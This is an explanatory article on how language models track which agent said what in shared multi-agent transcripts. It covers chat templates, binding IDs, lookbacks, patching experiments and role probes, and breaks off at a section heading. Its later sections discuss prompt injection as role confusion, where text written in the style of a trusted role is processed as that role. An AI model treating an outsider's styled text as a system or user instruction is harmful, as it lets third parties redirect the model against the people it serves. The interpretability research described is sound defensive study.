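# How language models track which agent said what in shared transcripts

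## How several agents' messages reach one model

A large language model is a program that continues text. An AI agent combines such a model with a harness, the software that assembles the model's input and carries out its actions, such as running code or sending a message. When several agents work on the same task, many systems coordinate them through a shared transcript, a running record of their messages that each agent reads before it writes. Each agent's model has to work out who made which claim. An agent that mistakes another agent's assignment for its own does the wrong job, and one that attributes a tester's finding to an agent that was guessing may ignore the finding.

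Researchers have proposed three ways a model might track who said what. It might link each speaker to each claim by an internal index, infer the speaker from the style of the text, or mainly separate its own words from everyone else's. Much of the evidence comes from two-party chats and lists of facts, so it matters exactly what input a model receives when there are three or more parties. The usual input format assumes one person talking to one assistant.

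### One stream of tokens

Models read tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A program that runs a chat model stores the conversation as a list of messages, then uses a fixed format called a chat template to turn the list into one stream. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running models, describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". The template puts a role tag at the head of each message to show whether it comes from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. System messages hold standing instructions, user messages normally come from a person, assistant messages are the model's own earlier replies, and tool messages contain the results of actions such as a web search.

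These tags work only because developers trained the model on conversations in the same format. Hugging Face compares two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. One model's format puts each user message between a pair of instruction markers and has no marker before the reply, while the other's puts a named marker before every message. Hugging Face warns that either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) reproduces the template of the Qwen models, in which the tag is an opening marker followed by the name of the role, written as a word.

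The template usually ends the stream with the tag that opens an assistant message, and the model writes from there. The stream is the model's only indication of whose turn it is, so if the harness omits this tag, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

A model's only record of what it wrote before is the text in the stream. As Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg (2026) point out in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts*, each call to a model is independent of the last, so the harness must supply the relevant history every time. The model receives its agent's own earlier messages as text under an assistant tag.

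### More agents than roles

Peleg Pelc and colleagues count four roles in current interfaces: system, user, assistant and tool. None is meant for a second assistant. In *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production*, an account of Google's Agent Development Kit, Lin (2025) likewise says that models do not natively distinguish "Assistant A" from "Assistant B". The harness therefore has to put another agent's message under a role meant for something else.

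Putting a colleague's messages under the assistant tag can cause problems, even though the colleague is an assistant too. Lin warns that an agent which sees another agent's messages under that tag will hallucinate that it performed the other's actions, though this is based on experience as a builder and not on a measurement. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, had pairs of agents solve mazes by talking to each other, and found that many providers' interfaces reject two assistant messages in a row and do not let a conversation start with one. According to Hugging Face, its text-generation software treats a final message under the assistant tag as an unfinished reply and has the model continue it. If a harness filed Ben's latest message this way, Ada's model would continue Ben's message instead of replying to it.

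Some systems use the assistant tag anyway. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a guide to passing a task from one agent to another, says it is as if the new agent "takes over the conversation" and can see the whole earlier history. The accompanying code reference of the same name documents an optional setting that joins the earlier transcript, including every party's words, into a single assistant message, with markers where the history starts and ends.

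Google's kit, by contrast, presents other agents' messages as user messages, phrased as though a user were recounting what had happened, according to Google's *Class EventConverter*, a reference page for programmers. A developer's forum post, *Is there a configuration to prevent ADK from sending previous agent output*, gives an example in which one agent summarises an article and a second translates the summary. The second agent's model receives the summary in a message with the user role, which opens with the first agent's name in square brackets and the word "said". The developer wanted to switch this off and learned that Google's team regarded it as intended behaviour.

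The user tag also has a drawback. Developers train models to treat users in a particular way, and Davidson and colleagues worry that a model will be too agreeable towards another agent whose words arrive under that tag. They considered putting the whole dialogue in a single user message, which should lessen the problem, but models are trained on alternating messages and have less practice at continuing a script. They kept the alternating format, explained in the system message that the user would relay another agent's words, and had the harness add a prefix marking each relayed message as the other agent's. These are sensible reasons for the design, but they don't show how much each arrangement affects attribution.

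With only one partner, a prefix meaning "the other agent" is enough. With two or more, the harness adds a speaker label, which is the agent's name written as ordinary text at the start of its message, such as "Ben:". Labels are also needed when one assistant serves several people. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models through interfaces with no separate role for each person. They put everyone's messages into one user role and tried three styles of label: a phrase with "says", a name with a colon, and XML tags. They list attribution errors among the main challenges and expect more of them with more users and longer inputs. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, a review of 58 studies by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), describes the related risk that an assistant treats a third party's speech as its main user's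 input. Both papers are about human speakers. Agents face the same lack of separate roles, and two agents may also run on the same model and write alike.

A speaker label is a less reliable sign of who is speaking than a role tag. Role tags use markers reserved for the template, but a label is ordinary text, so any agent can type "Ben:" in the middle of a message.

Some teams of agents have no shared transcript. In the coding agent OpenCode and the personal assistant OpenClaw, both of which Peleg Pelc and colleagues examined, the main agent calls a helper agent as it would call a tool, and neither receives the other's full history. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes teams in which each agent has its own input and the members write to each other's mailboxes. These designs leave fewer speakers to confuse in any one input, but the agents have no common record.

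### Ada, Ben and Cal

In the example used throughout, three agents have to decide when to release a piece of software. Ada plans the release, Ben runs the tests and Cal represents customer support. A person sets the task, Ada proposes releasing on Friday, Ben reports that test 7 fails, and Cal asks for a delay to Monday. Suppose the harness puts each agent's own messages under the assistant tag and everyone else's under the user tag, with speaker labels for the other agents. The table shows each piece of the streams for Ada's model and Ben's model, in order.

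| Piece of the stream | In Ada's input | In Ben's input |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | system tag, "You are Ada. You plan the release." | system tag, "You are Ben. You run the tests." |
| The person's task | user tag, "Agree on a release date." | user tag, "Agree on a release date." |
| The proposal | assistant tag, "I propose that we release on Friday." | user tag, "Ada: I propose that we release on Friday." |
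| The test report | user tag, "Ben: Test 7 fails." | assistant tag, "Test 7 fails." |
| The request for a delay | user tag, "Cal: Please delay the release to Monday." | user tag, "Cal: Please delay the release to Monday." |
| End of the stream | assistant tag, nothing after it yet | assistant tag, nothing after it yet |

Apart from the standing instructions, only two rows differ between the two inputs. Ada's proposal has the assistant tag and no label in Ada's input, but the user tag and a label in Ben's. Ben's report has the user tag and a label in Ada's input, but the assistant tag and no label in Ben's. Cal's request is identical in both, token for token. Both inputs also end with the same assistant tag, which opens a message by Ada in Ada's input and a message by Ben in Ben's. The assistant tag refers to the agent whose input it appears in, much as "I" refers to whoever is speaking.

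In Ada's input, messages from the person, Ben and Cal all carry the user tag. Only the labels tell them apart, and the person's messages can be recognised only because they have no label.

If the harness had joined everything into one block of text inside a user message, Ada's proposal would be labelled "Ada:" in Ada's own input too. The model could then recognise the proposal as its own only by matching that label to the name in its instructions. If the harness had put the whole block under the assistant tag, the tag would wrongly mark Ben's report and Cal's request as Ada's. Each arrangement contains the same record of who said what but gives the model different cues, so a finding about one need not hold for another. Even small layout changes can affect behaviour. When Peleg Pelc and colleagues removed a single agent's earlier reasoning from its history, the agent did worse on reasoning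 tasks and slightly better on coding tasks.

### Five failures

Ada's model can make several kinds of error when it writes the next message, and they are easy to confuse with one another. The right-hand column gives a line Ada might write in each case.

| Term | Meaning | Ada's next message |
|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | crediting a statement to the wrong speaker | "Cal reported that test 7 fails." |
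| Misclaiming | giving another agent's assignment or statement as one's own | "I ran the tests and found that test 7 fails." |
| Role confusion | treating text as coming from a role other than the one its tag gives | "My system instructions require a delay to Monday." |
| Echoing | abandoning one's assigned identity and taking on the partner's language, aims or decisions | "Speaking for customer support, I need this delay." |
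| Position adoption | coming to state another agent's view as one's own, for whatever reason | "We should release on Monday." |

An agent misclaims a statement when it attributes someone else's statement to itself. This kind of misattribution deserves its own name because the assistant tag directly affects it, and because an agent can also misclaim an assignment, as when Ada announces that it will rerun tests that were assigned to another agent.

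Role confusion is a mistake about a message's role tag, whereas misattribution means getting the sender wrong. If Ada obeys Cal's request believing that it came from the person, that is misattribution, because the label names Cal. It is not role confusion, because the harness did put the message under the user tag. In the table's example of role confusion, Ada treats a user message as having the authority of a system instruction.

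Echoing goes further than crediting one statement to the wrong agent. When Ada echoes Cal, it stops acting as the release planner and speaks as Cal would, and it may do so without misreporting anyone's words. Ada can also echo Ben without changing its view about the date, just by taking on Ben's job and way of writing.

Position adoption need not be a failure. Ada proposed Friday and now says Monday, which was Cal's idea. But Ben has reported a failing test, which is a good reason to wait. If Ada changed its mind for this reason, it made no attribution error, because attribution concerns who said what in the record, not which release date is best. Ada can change its position and still attribute each statement correctly: "I proposed Friday, but Cal is right about Monday, given what Ben found." If Ada wrote instead that it had argued for Monday from the start, it would also be misclaiming.

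The sentence "We should release on Monday" does not by itself show whether Ada was persuaded, deferred to another agent, or was confused about who had proposed what. Asking Ada afterwards who first suggested Monday helps only partly, because the model rereads the transcript to answer. A correct reply shows that it can identify the speaker when asked, but not whether it did so when it changed its position. To get closer to an answer, researchers examine the model's internal computations.

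### Inside the model

For every token in the stream the model computes long lists of numbers, its activations, in a series of layers. The main list for a token, often thousands of numbers long, is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds something to it:

state after a layer = state before it + what the layer adds

At first, the list for "Monday" reflects little more than the word itself. Some layers later, it may also reflect that Monday is a proposed release date and, if the model tracks who said what, that Cal proposed it. The model computes the probability of each possible next token from the last token's list after the final layer.

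Attention heads move information from one token to another. Each layer has a number of them. For every token, a head computes three shorter lists: a query, which works like a search term; a key, which works like an index entry; and a value, which is the content to pass on. The head scores how well the query of token i matches the key of token j by multiplying the two lists number by number, summing, and scaling by the lists' length d:

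score(i, j) = (query of i · key of j) / √d

The attention head turns the scores into weights that add up to one, takes the weighted sum of the values, transforms the result, and adds it to the residual stream of token i. If someone asks Ada who reported the failing test, a head at the end of the question might put most of its weight on the tokens of Ben's message and retrieve information that leads to the answer "Ben".

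In models of this kind, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the position of a speaker label matters. Because "Ben:" comes before "Test 7 fails", the activations at those words can include information about Ben. If the harness put the name after the message, those activations could not contain it, and the model would have to connect the name to the claim at a later token.

The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. Later tokens can draw on the transcript only through this cache, so any information about speakers that the model uses as it writes must be there, whether in the entries for the label, the claim or some token in between. Lin notes that systems can also reuse these keys and values from one call to the next as long as the start of the input stays the same. Ada's and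 Ben's inputs already differ in the system message, so Cal's request can produce different keys and values in the two caches even though its text is identical.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. They might collect the activations at the word "fails" from thousands of transcripts in which Ada, Ben or Cal makes the report, train the probe to name the speaker, and then test it on new transcripts. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A careless design can also mislead. If Ben makes most of the test reports in the training data, for example, the probe may learn to recognise test reports rather than Ben's identity.

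Activation patching tests for use. Researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, say an original in which Ben reports the failure and a variant in which Cal does, and ask in both who reported it. Then they rerun the original, but replace the activations at one place, for example at "fails" in layer 20, with those from the variant. If the answer moves from Ben to Cal, those activations help determine whom the model credits. With D standing for the model's preference for "Cal" over "Ben" as the answer, the size of the effect is

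effect = (D after patching − D original) / (D variant − D original)

A value of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means it had the same effect as changing the speaker in the text. A value near 0 doesn't rule out that the replaced part carries information about the speaker, because the model may also store that information somewhere the researchers did not replace.

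## The view that models link each speaker to a claim by a shared index

A model could keep track of who said what by giving a speaker's name and claim the same internal marker. If Ben says "Test 7 fails", the model could later retrieve his claim by finding the one whose marker matches the marker on his name, without having stored the name alongside the claim. The link between name and claim is called a binding, and the marker is called a binding ID. Activation patching experiments provide detailed evidence for such markers, but nearly all of it comes from short artificial texts about people and objects, and hardly any from conversations.

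### Swapping half of a pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short passages, for example saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model numbers the pairs as it reads. The activations at "Alice" and "France" each hold the number 0 along with the name or country, and those at "Bob" and "Thailand" hold the number 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country with Bob's number. The numbers don't depend on which names and countries appear.

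This hypothesis makes two predictions. One is factorizability, which means that researchers can replace one half of a pair without breaking the binding. Suppose the first sentence of another passage places Carol in the capital of Italy. If the activations at "Italy" replace those at "France", the model should answer "Rome" when asked about Alice, because the activations at "Italy" and "Alice" both hold the number 0, even though they come from different passages. If the model had stored "Carol" together with "Italy", the swap would not connect Italy to Alice. Feng and Steinhardt made such swaps in LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, and the answers about Alice changed as predicted, while those about Bob stayed the same. When they replaced the activations at both the name and the country, the model answered correctly about the new person and spread its guesses almost evenly when asked about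 Alice.

The other prediction is position independence, meaning that the model should match index numbers regardless of where the items appear in the text. The models in this study apply position information separately in every layer, so researchers can change a token's apparent position without changing the rest of its activations. Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names past each other until they had exchanged places, and the answers hardly changed. When they moved the countries, the model favoured whichever country came later, regardless of whom the question was about. They regard this as a general bias rather than part of the binding.

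The markers also have a simple form. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the activations at an attribute such as "France" are the sum of two lists of numbers, one for the content and one for the marker:

activations at attribute a in pair k = f(a) + b(k)

If so, subtracting the activations of first-place attributes from those of second-place attributes, averaged over many passages, should cancel the content and leave only the difference between the markers, b(1) − b(0). They estimated this difference from 500 samples, then added it to the first country and subtracted it from the second, so the countries exchanged markers but kept their content. Accuracy on the original pairs, corrected for the bias towards later countries, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. The model now placed Alice in the capital of Thailand and Bob in the capital of France. Exchanging the names' markers had the same effect,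 and exchanging both sets at once brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random lists of the same size had almost no effect. These results are hard to explain unless the model uses the markers to answer.

Feng and Steinhardt found such markers in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and their interventions worked better in larger models. The markers also transferred between tasks. In passages about three people and their countries, accuracy was 88% with markers estimated from the same kind of passage and 71% with markers taken from sentences about coloured shapes, compared with 33% by chance. Models seem to reuse one set of markers for many kinds of text. This is the best reason to expect the markers in transcripts too. However, the model confused two pairs when the researchers gave them markers that lay close together.

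### Markers of order

According to Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, markers differ largely by the order in which the items appear. They used lists of seven pairs, which begin like "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and end with an unfinished sentence, "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box's name in the unfinished sentence and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In the middle layers, such as layer 8 of Llama2-7B, the boxes lined up along one direction according to their place in the list, which Dai and colleagues call an ordering ID.

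They then moved the activations at "Z" along that direction:

x* = x + α Bᵀ(Bx + βv)

Here x is the original list of activations and x* is the new one. B picks out the coordinates that represent order, v is the size of one step, β is the number of steps, and α scales the whole change. After one step, the model completed the sentence with "stone" instead of "coffee". After two steps, it answered "map", the third object in the list. After three, it answered "map" again instead of the fourth object. Dai and colleagues say such repeats occur because each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step may not reach the next range. Over 1,000 lists, the model's preference for an object peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched the object's place in the list.

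This is compatible with position independence, because an item's order in the list is different from its position in the text. Adding a phrase such as "I will find out that" before the list moves every box later in the text but leaves Box Z first. Dai and colleagues found that the coordinate followed the order closely and was almost uncorrelated with the length of the added phrase.

A more serious problem is that two items can share a place in the order without belonging together. Dai and colleagues rewrote the lists to mention an object and a box near each other without saying that one was in the other. The ordering coordinates of the object and the box were still almost as strongly correlated as before. So the direction they found mainly represents order, and only slightly represents whether two items are related.

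Matching by a shared index works in lists where the first object is always in the first box, but it can fail in a transcript where an agent speaks more than once. If Ada speaks again after Cal, the new claim is the fourth, but Ada is still the first of the three agents to have spoken. A model could not match the fourth claim to the fourth speaker, because there is no fourth speaker. It would need ordering IDs for the messages and a record of which speaker each message belongs to. Dai and colleagues did include lists in which one box held several objects. Closeness along the ordering direction still helped to show which object went with which box, but they measured this without intervening on it.

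### Retrieving a speaker step by step

A marker is useful only if the model can find the matching one later. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced this process, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what one of them believes a container holds.

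This process is called a lookback. It begins with a source reference, which is information at an early token, such as a marker for "first character". Attention heads copy it to two places. One copy, the address, goes to a token that also holds information the model may need later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a token near the end of the text, where the model works out its answer. The pointer shapes that token's query, and the address shapes the earlier token's key. Because both copies come from the same source, they match, so the head attends mostly to the earlier token and brings the payload forward. This arrangement suits a model that has to read a story before it knows the question.

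Answering a question takes two lookbacks. At the word "beer", the model stores the ordering IDs of Bob and the bottle as an address, with the drink's ordering ID as the payload. The question about Bob and the bottle supplies the matching pointers, so the model retrieves the drink's ordering ID, which marks it as the first drink. The model then uses that ID as a pointer in the second lookback, whose payload is the word "beer".

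An experiment by Prakash and colleagues shows that a marker for the answer reaches the last token before the word itself does. They took a story whose answer was "coffee", the second drink, and patched its last token with activations from another story. The other story had new drinks and listed the characters and containers in reverse order, so its answer was "tea", the first drink. Patching layers beyond 56 made the model answer "tea", because the word had already reached the last token. Patching layers between 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the correct answer to neither story. The patch had carried over only the marker for "first drink", which the model applied to the original story.

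Another experiment changed the ordering IDs at the characters and containers. When the model recomputed everything that followed, the address and the pointer changed together, so the answer mostly stayed the same. With the activations at the drinks frozen, only the pointer changed, and the answer switched to the other drink. An account in which the model simply passes the words along would not predict this difference.

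Suppose someone asks Ada's model "Who said test 7 fails?" and the model works as these accounts describe. The steps below are hypothetical, and nobody appears to have traced them in a shared transcript.

1. The model reads the label "Ben:" and marks Ben as the second speaker, after Ada. It then marks "Test 7 fails" as the second claim. This marker on the claim is the source reference.
2. At the full stop of Ben's message, it stores a copy of "second claim" as the address and puts "second speaker" beside it as the payload. It can do so because the label comes before the claim.
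3. When the question repeats the words "test 7 fails", the model connects them to the earlier claim and copies "second claim" to the end of the question as the pointer.
4. An attention head at the end of the question matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the payload, "second speaker".
5. The model uses "second speaker" as the pointer in another lookback. It matches a copy of the same marker at Ben's label, where the payload is the name, and the model answers "Ben".

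If the head in step 4 matched the address in Cal's message, the model would answer "Cal". That would be a misattribution, even though the model still had the test result right.

Prakash and colleagues gave models a person and asked about a thing, whereas identifying who said what requires going from a claim to a person. Some evidence suggests that markers work in this direction too. Feng and Steinhardt wrote passages linking people, countries and hobbies, for example that Carol from Italy likes arts, and asked who from a certain country had a certain hobby. Exchanging the markers redirected the answers almost every time.

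The lookback evidence shows only how capable models succeed. Prakash and colleagues examined only models that scored above 80% on the task, and each experiment used 80 stories for which the model had answered correctly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model excluded from the internal analysis, scored 72% when the characters could not see each other's actions and 31% when the story specified who could see whom. The stories also had just two characters, so the markers only had to distinguish the first from the second.

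### Speakers in video

The closest direct test on speakers uses video. In *Who Says What*, Jung, Jang and Chung (2026) studied four models that process text, sound and images together: video-SALMONN2+ (7 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Omni (3 billion and 7 billion) and MiniCPM-o-4.5 (9 billion). Each video showed four animals, one in each quarter of the screen, each saying the name of a different country. The model had to complete a sentence such as "Japan is said by the" or, in the reverse task, name the country a given animal had said.

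They found that the models use different indexes for sound and images. A spoken word gets a marker for its place in the speaking order, and an animal gets one for its place on the screen. In one video, the tiger is at the top right and speaks fourth and last, saying "Japan". To complete the sentence, the model turns "Japan" into the marker for the fourth utterance, converts that into the marker for the top right, and retrieves the animal there, a tiger.

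Patching supports each of these steps. Jung and colleagues made a second version of a video in which two animals swapped speaking turns, then copied the activations at "Japan" from that version into the original run. This shifted the model's preference towards the other animal. At the last word of the sentence, patches from videos in which the two animals had swapped places had the strongest effect in late layers. In the deepest layers, the strongest patches came from videos that replaced the original animal with a new one, which fits the final step of retrieving the content.

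In these experiments, the prompt first gave the correct pairs for the other three animals, because the models mostly failed without these examples. The table gives each model's accuracy on the sentences. For the last column, Jung and colleagues removed the examples and instead patched in average activations from successful runs for the conversion from speaking order to screen position.

| Model | No examples | Three examples | Three examples but no video | No examples, with patch |
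|---|---|---|---|---|
| video-SALMONN2+ (7B) | 27.0% | 99.2% | 1.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 29.6% | 100.0% | 12.5% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (3B) | 28.7% | 99.9% | 12.5% | 45.4% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 (9B) | 0.0% | 99.3% | 0.1% | not reported |

A model with three of the four pairs in its prompt could find the fourth by elimination. Jung and colleagues reasonably reply that patching the marker at "Japan" moves the answer to the animal that goes with the new marker, which elimination would not predict. The improvement in the last column also suggests that the same attention heads matter without the examples. Still, the near-perfect scores with examples shouldn't be taken as a measure of how well these models attribute speech.

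The conversion from speaking order to screen position was also where the models went wrong. Without examples, they still connected "Japan" to the right utterance but often failed to connect that utterance to the right animal. Such models have difficulty recognising speakers even without images. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Omni, a later model in the same family, scored 61% on a simple task that depends on knowing who is speaking, where guessing would score 50%.

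Jung and colleagues extended the work to five and six speakers, but only with video-SALMONN2+ and only by correlation. They correlated the similarities among the model's activations with those expected if the activations represented speaking order, screen position or content. At the country's name in the sentence, the correlation with speaking order was 0.52 for five speakers and 0.45 for six. At the animal's name in the reverse task, the correlation with screen position was 0.66 for five speakers and 0.57 for six. The evidence for the conversion step was weaker. With six speakers in the reverse task, the correlation at the last word peaked at 0.26 for speaking order, below the 0.32 for screen position, although the peak for speaking order came two layers later, as expected under this account. The markers therefore seem to be present with six speakers, but these figures don't show whether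 the model uses them. Correlations were similar but weaker in about 2,000 real clips, each with just two speakers.

In a text transcript, the label puts the speaker's name right before the message, so the model avoids the hardest part of this task, matching a voice to a face. We can therefore learn little about text from the models' low scores when they were given no examples. It is more relevant that these models used markers for order and place to match speech to speakers, and that these markers don't depend on what the speakers said or looked like.

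### From short sentences to long messages

In most of the text experiments, the name and the attribute are a few words apart in one sentence. Feng and Steinhardt put them slightly farther apart in passages that name both people first and then both countries. Markers from these passages worked almost as well in the usual ones, with 87% accuracy, so the binding doesn't seem to require the name and attribute to be side by side.

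A speaker label in a transcript may apply to several paragraphs. The nearest equivalent in Feng and Steinhardt's work is a set of one-sentence biographies, each with a heading such as "About Alice:", from which the model had to infer a person's occupation. Replacing the activations at the name changed the answers as predicted, but replacing those at the first token of the biography did not. The rest of the biography still described the original person, so the test doesn't show whether every token of a long message has its speaker's marker or only a few do.

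*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) distinguishes a slot for the current entity from one for the previous entity. Its texts are closer to the layout of a transcript, with a character's name and a colon followed by four sentences that hint at a trait such as patience. A probe on Qwen3-32B identified the trait almost perfectly at the end of each sentence. However, each sentence may have hinted at the trait on its own, so the probe's success there doesn't show that the model had linked the whole description to the name.

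Work on novels gives some support for this view in real text. In *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Attali and Epure (2026) built a system that credits 94.5% of quotations to the right speaker. It uses an encoder, a model that analyses a whole passage but doesn't continue it. Their analysis suggests that even before any training on quotations, encoders hold information connecting expressions such as "she" to people mentioned much earlier. Chat models might do the same, but the finding is about encoders, and chat models can draw only on earlier tokens.

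Binding IDs have a known exception, in a task laid out much like a transcript. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13B, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, a multiple-choice task in which each option consisted of a letter, a colon and a word, as in "A: Positive". The activations at the end of the word also held the letter, so the model had linked the two directly, without a shared marker. A transcript line such as "Ben: Test 7 fails." has the same layout. If a model stores "Ben" itself with the claim, exchanging order markers would not change which speaker it links to the claim. One task in one model can't establish which method a model uses for speaker labels, but it shows that we can't safely assume the model uses binding IDs.

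Disputed and repeated claims would be a harder test of the view. Suppose Cal writes, "Ben is wrong that test 7 fails." The claim now appears under both labels, and Cal's message also names Ben. A marker that only links a speaker to a claim cannot distinguish asserting the claim from denying it, so the model would also have to bind the speaker's attitude. It might be able to do this, since the passages about Carol show that models can bind three items, and Prakash and colleagues found evidence of an additional lookback when a story states that one character can observe another. But none of these experiments include one person quoting or contradicting another.

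A model may also take a shortcut by matching names. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct relied heavily on such matches when deciding whether to cite a document in its input. When the document and the question both mentioned Uganda, the activations at "Uganda" in the question reflected the match, and patching them was enough to restore or remove the citation. The study did not examine whom the model credits, but a similar shortcut in a transcript could lead from "test 7" to any message that mentions test 7, including Cal's denial. More turns would make attribution harder still, since Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger found in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) that retrieval by position weakens in long lists.

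The agent's own messages raise a separate problem. In Ada's input, Ada's proposal has an assistant tag and no label, and the name "Ada" appears only in the standing instructions. To answer that Ada proposed Friday, the model has to connect the claim to the tag and the tag to the name. The patching experiments don't test this connection, because their passages and stories always give a person's name alongside what that person does or likes.

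A search for studies that patch speaker labels in text dialogue found none, although one may exist. The experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could use many transcripts to estimate the difference between the markers for Ben's and Cal's messages, then swap the markers at every token of the two messages. If the index view is right, the model should attribute the test report to Cal and the request for a delay to Ben, and still repeat both messages accurately. Ben and Cal would have to write in the same style, because otherwise the model might identify the author from the wording.

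## The view that models judge the speaker from how the text sounds

On this view, a model guesses the source of each passage from its style and subject, and treats a tag or label as just one more clue. If Ben writes clipped test reports and Cal writes like someone answering customers' emails, a model could tell their messages apart by the wording and ignore the labels. Most of the evidence is about roles such as user and assistant, and little is about individual agents. The main support comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), which found that when text sounds like one role but is tagged as another, the model's activations mostly reflect the role it sounds like.

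### Probes that can learn only the tags

Ye and colleagues built role probes, which estimate a token's role from its activations. The five roles were system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning. Reasoning is a separate role because many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the chat template gives this text its own tag.

Trained on ordinary conversations, such a probe could label nearly every token correctly without revealing anything about the tags. Text under a user tag is mostly questions and requests, and text under a reasoning tag is mostly rough notes, so the probe could rely on those differences alone. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of web text, none of them from conversations, and put each passage under all five tags. Because every word appears equally often under every tag, the probe can't use style to predict the tag and can only learn how a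 tag changes the activations of the words that follow it. They also excluded the tags' own tokens and added filler text so that a passage's position would not reveal its role.

For each token, the probe gives a probability for each role:

score for role r at token t = P(r | activations at t)

The user score of a passage is this probability for the user role, averaged over the passage's tokens, and the other scores are calculated the same way. Ye and colleagues kept only probes that also identified roles correctly in real conversations, which the probes were not trained on.

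### The same conversation with different tags

They first tested the probes on a short chat in which a user asked gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, about growing tomatoes. The chat included the model's reasoning as well as its answers. They ran it through the model with the correct tags, then with no tags, and finally with everything inside a user tag.

| Text in the style of | Score shown | Correct tags | No tags | All inside a user tag |
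|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model's reasoning | reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| the user | user | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| the assistant | assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The reasoning and assistant scores in the last column barely changed, though they would be close to zero if tags determined which speaker the model perceived. The reasoning-style text had a user score of just 2% despite being inside a user tag.

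One chat about tomatoes is weak evidence for a general claim, so Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with 200 conversations and four open models. Each model wrote its own assistant replies, so the test used that model's own style. This time the researchers put whole conversations inside a tool tag.

| Model | User-style text, user score with user tag | User score with tool tag | Tool score with tool tag | Assistant-style text, assistant score with assistant tag | Assistant score with tool tag | Tool score with tool tag |
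|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% | 96.8% | 85.1% | 12.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 93.4% | 4.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 7.2% |

The wrong tag had some effect. In gpt-oss-20b, for example, it lowered the user score by 12 points. But the tool score never reached 20%, and later layers did not correct earlier ones.

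Sentence structure seems to matter more than vocabulary. Passages in the style of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, placed under a user tag, had an average reasoning score of 79%. Replacing one typical two-word phrase lowered it to 65%, and turning the clipped fragments into ordinary sentences lowered it to 42%. A complete rewrite that kept the argument lowered it to 20%.

Besides style, the text's position affected the probe's scores. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system message at the 100th token. The message's system score was about 5%, while untagged text at the very start scored close to 100%. In gpt-oss-20b, at least, the probe's system score mostly reflects how early the text comes. Plain statements about the source also had an effect. When the researchers put one fixed instruction into 212 different framings,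 those that attributed it to the user made up 24% of the framings but all of the top 5% by user score. This is relevant to shared transcripts because a speaker label is also a plain statement about the source.

### How much the probes show

Ye and colleagues conclude that style and tags feed into the same internal feature, so the model treats text that sounds like a role the same as text tagged with that role. The measurements support the weaker claim that style and tags both shift activations along the directions the probes measure. Their effects could still differ in other directions. The probes also identify tags accurately in neutral web text, so the model does register a tag when the style does not conflict with it.

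The test with whole conversations has another weakness. Questions and answers still alternate even inside a single tag, so the model may be recognising a dialogue from this order as well as from the style of each passage.

Ye and colleagues tested whether the role signal predicts the model's behaviour, but did not patch the signal to see whether the behaviour followed. They gave gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts in which the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions, and used the ratio of the system and user scores to predict which instruction the model would follow. The prediction had an AUC of 0.74, where AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen case of one kind above a randomly chosen case of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predicting from the number of tokens gave 0.59. The role scores therefore carry some information about what the model will do,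 but leave much unexplained.

Gupta and Tembey (2026) got more modest results in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, which adapted the role probes to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They used the system score to distinguish documents containing an outsider's instructions from ordinary documents, and got an AUC of 0.71 for Qwen and 0.77 for Gemma. When they counted only the instructions that the model went on to follow, the AUCs rose to 0.82 and 0.80, as one would expect if the perceived role affects behaviour. This was not an exact replication, because Ye and colleagues had used the user and reasoning scores for such text.

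### Content cues and structural cues

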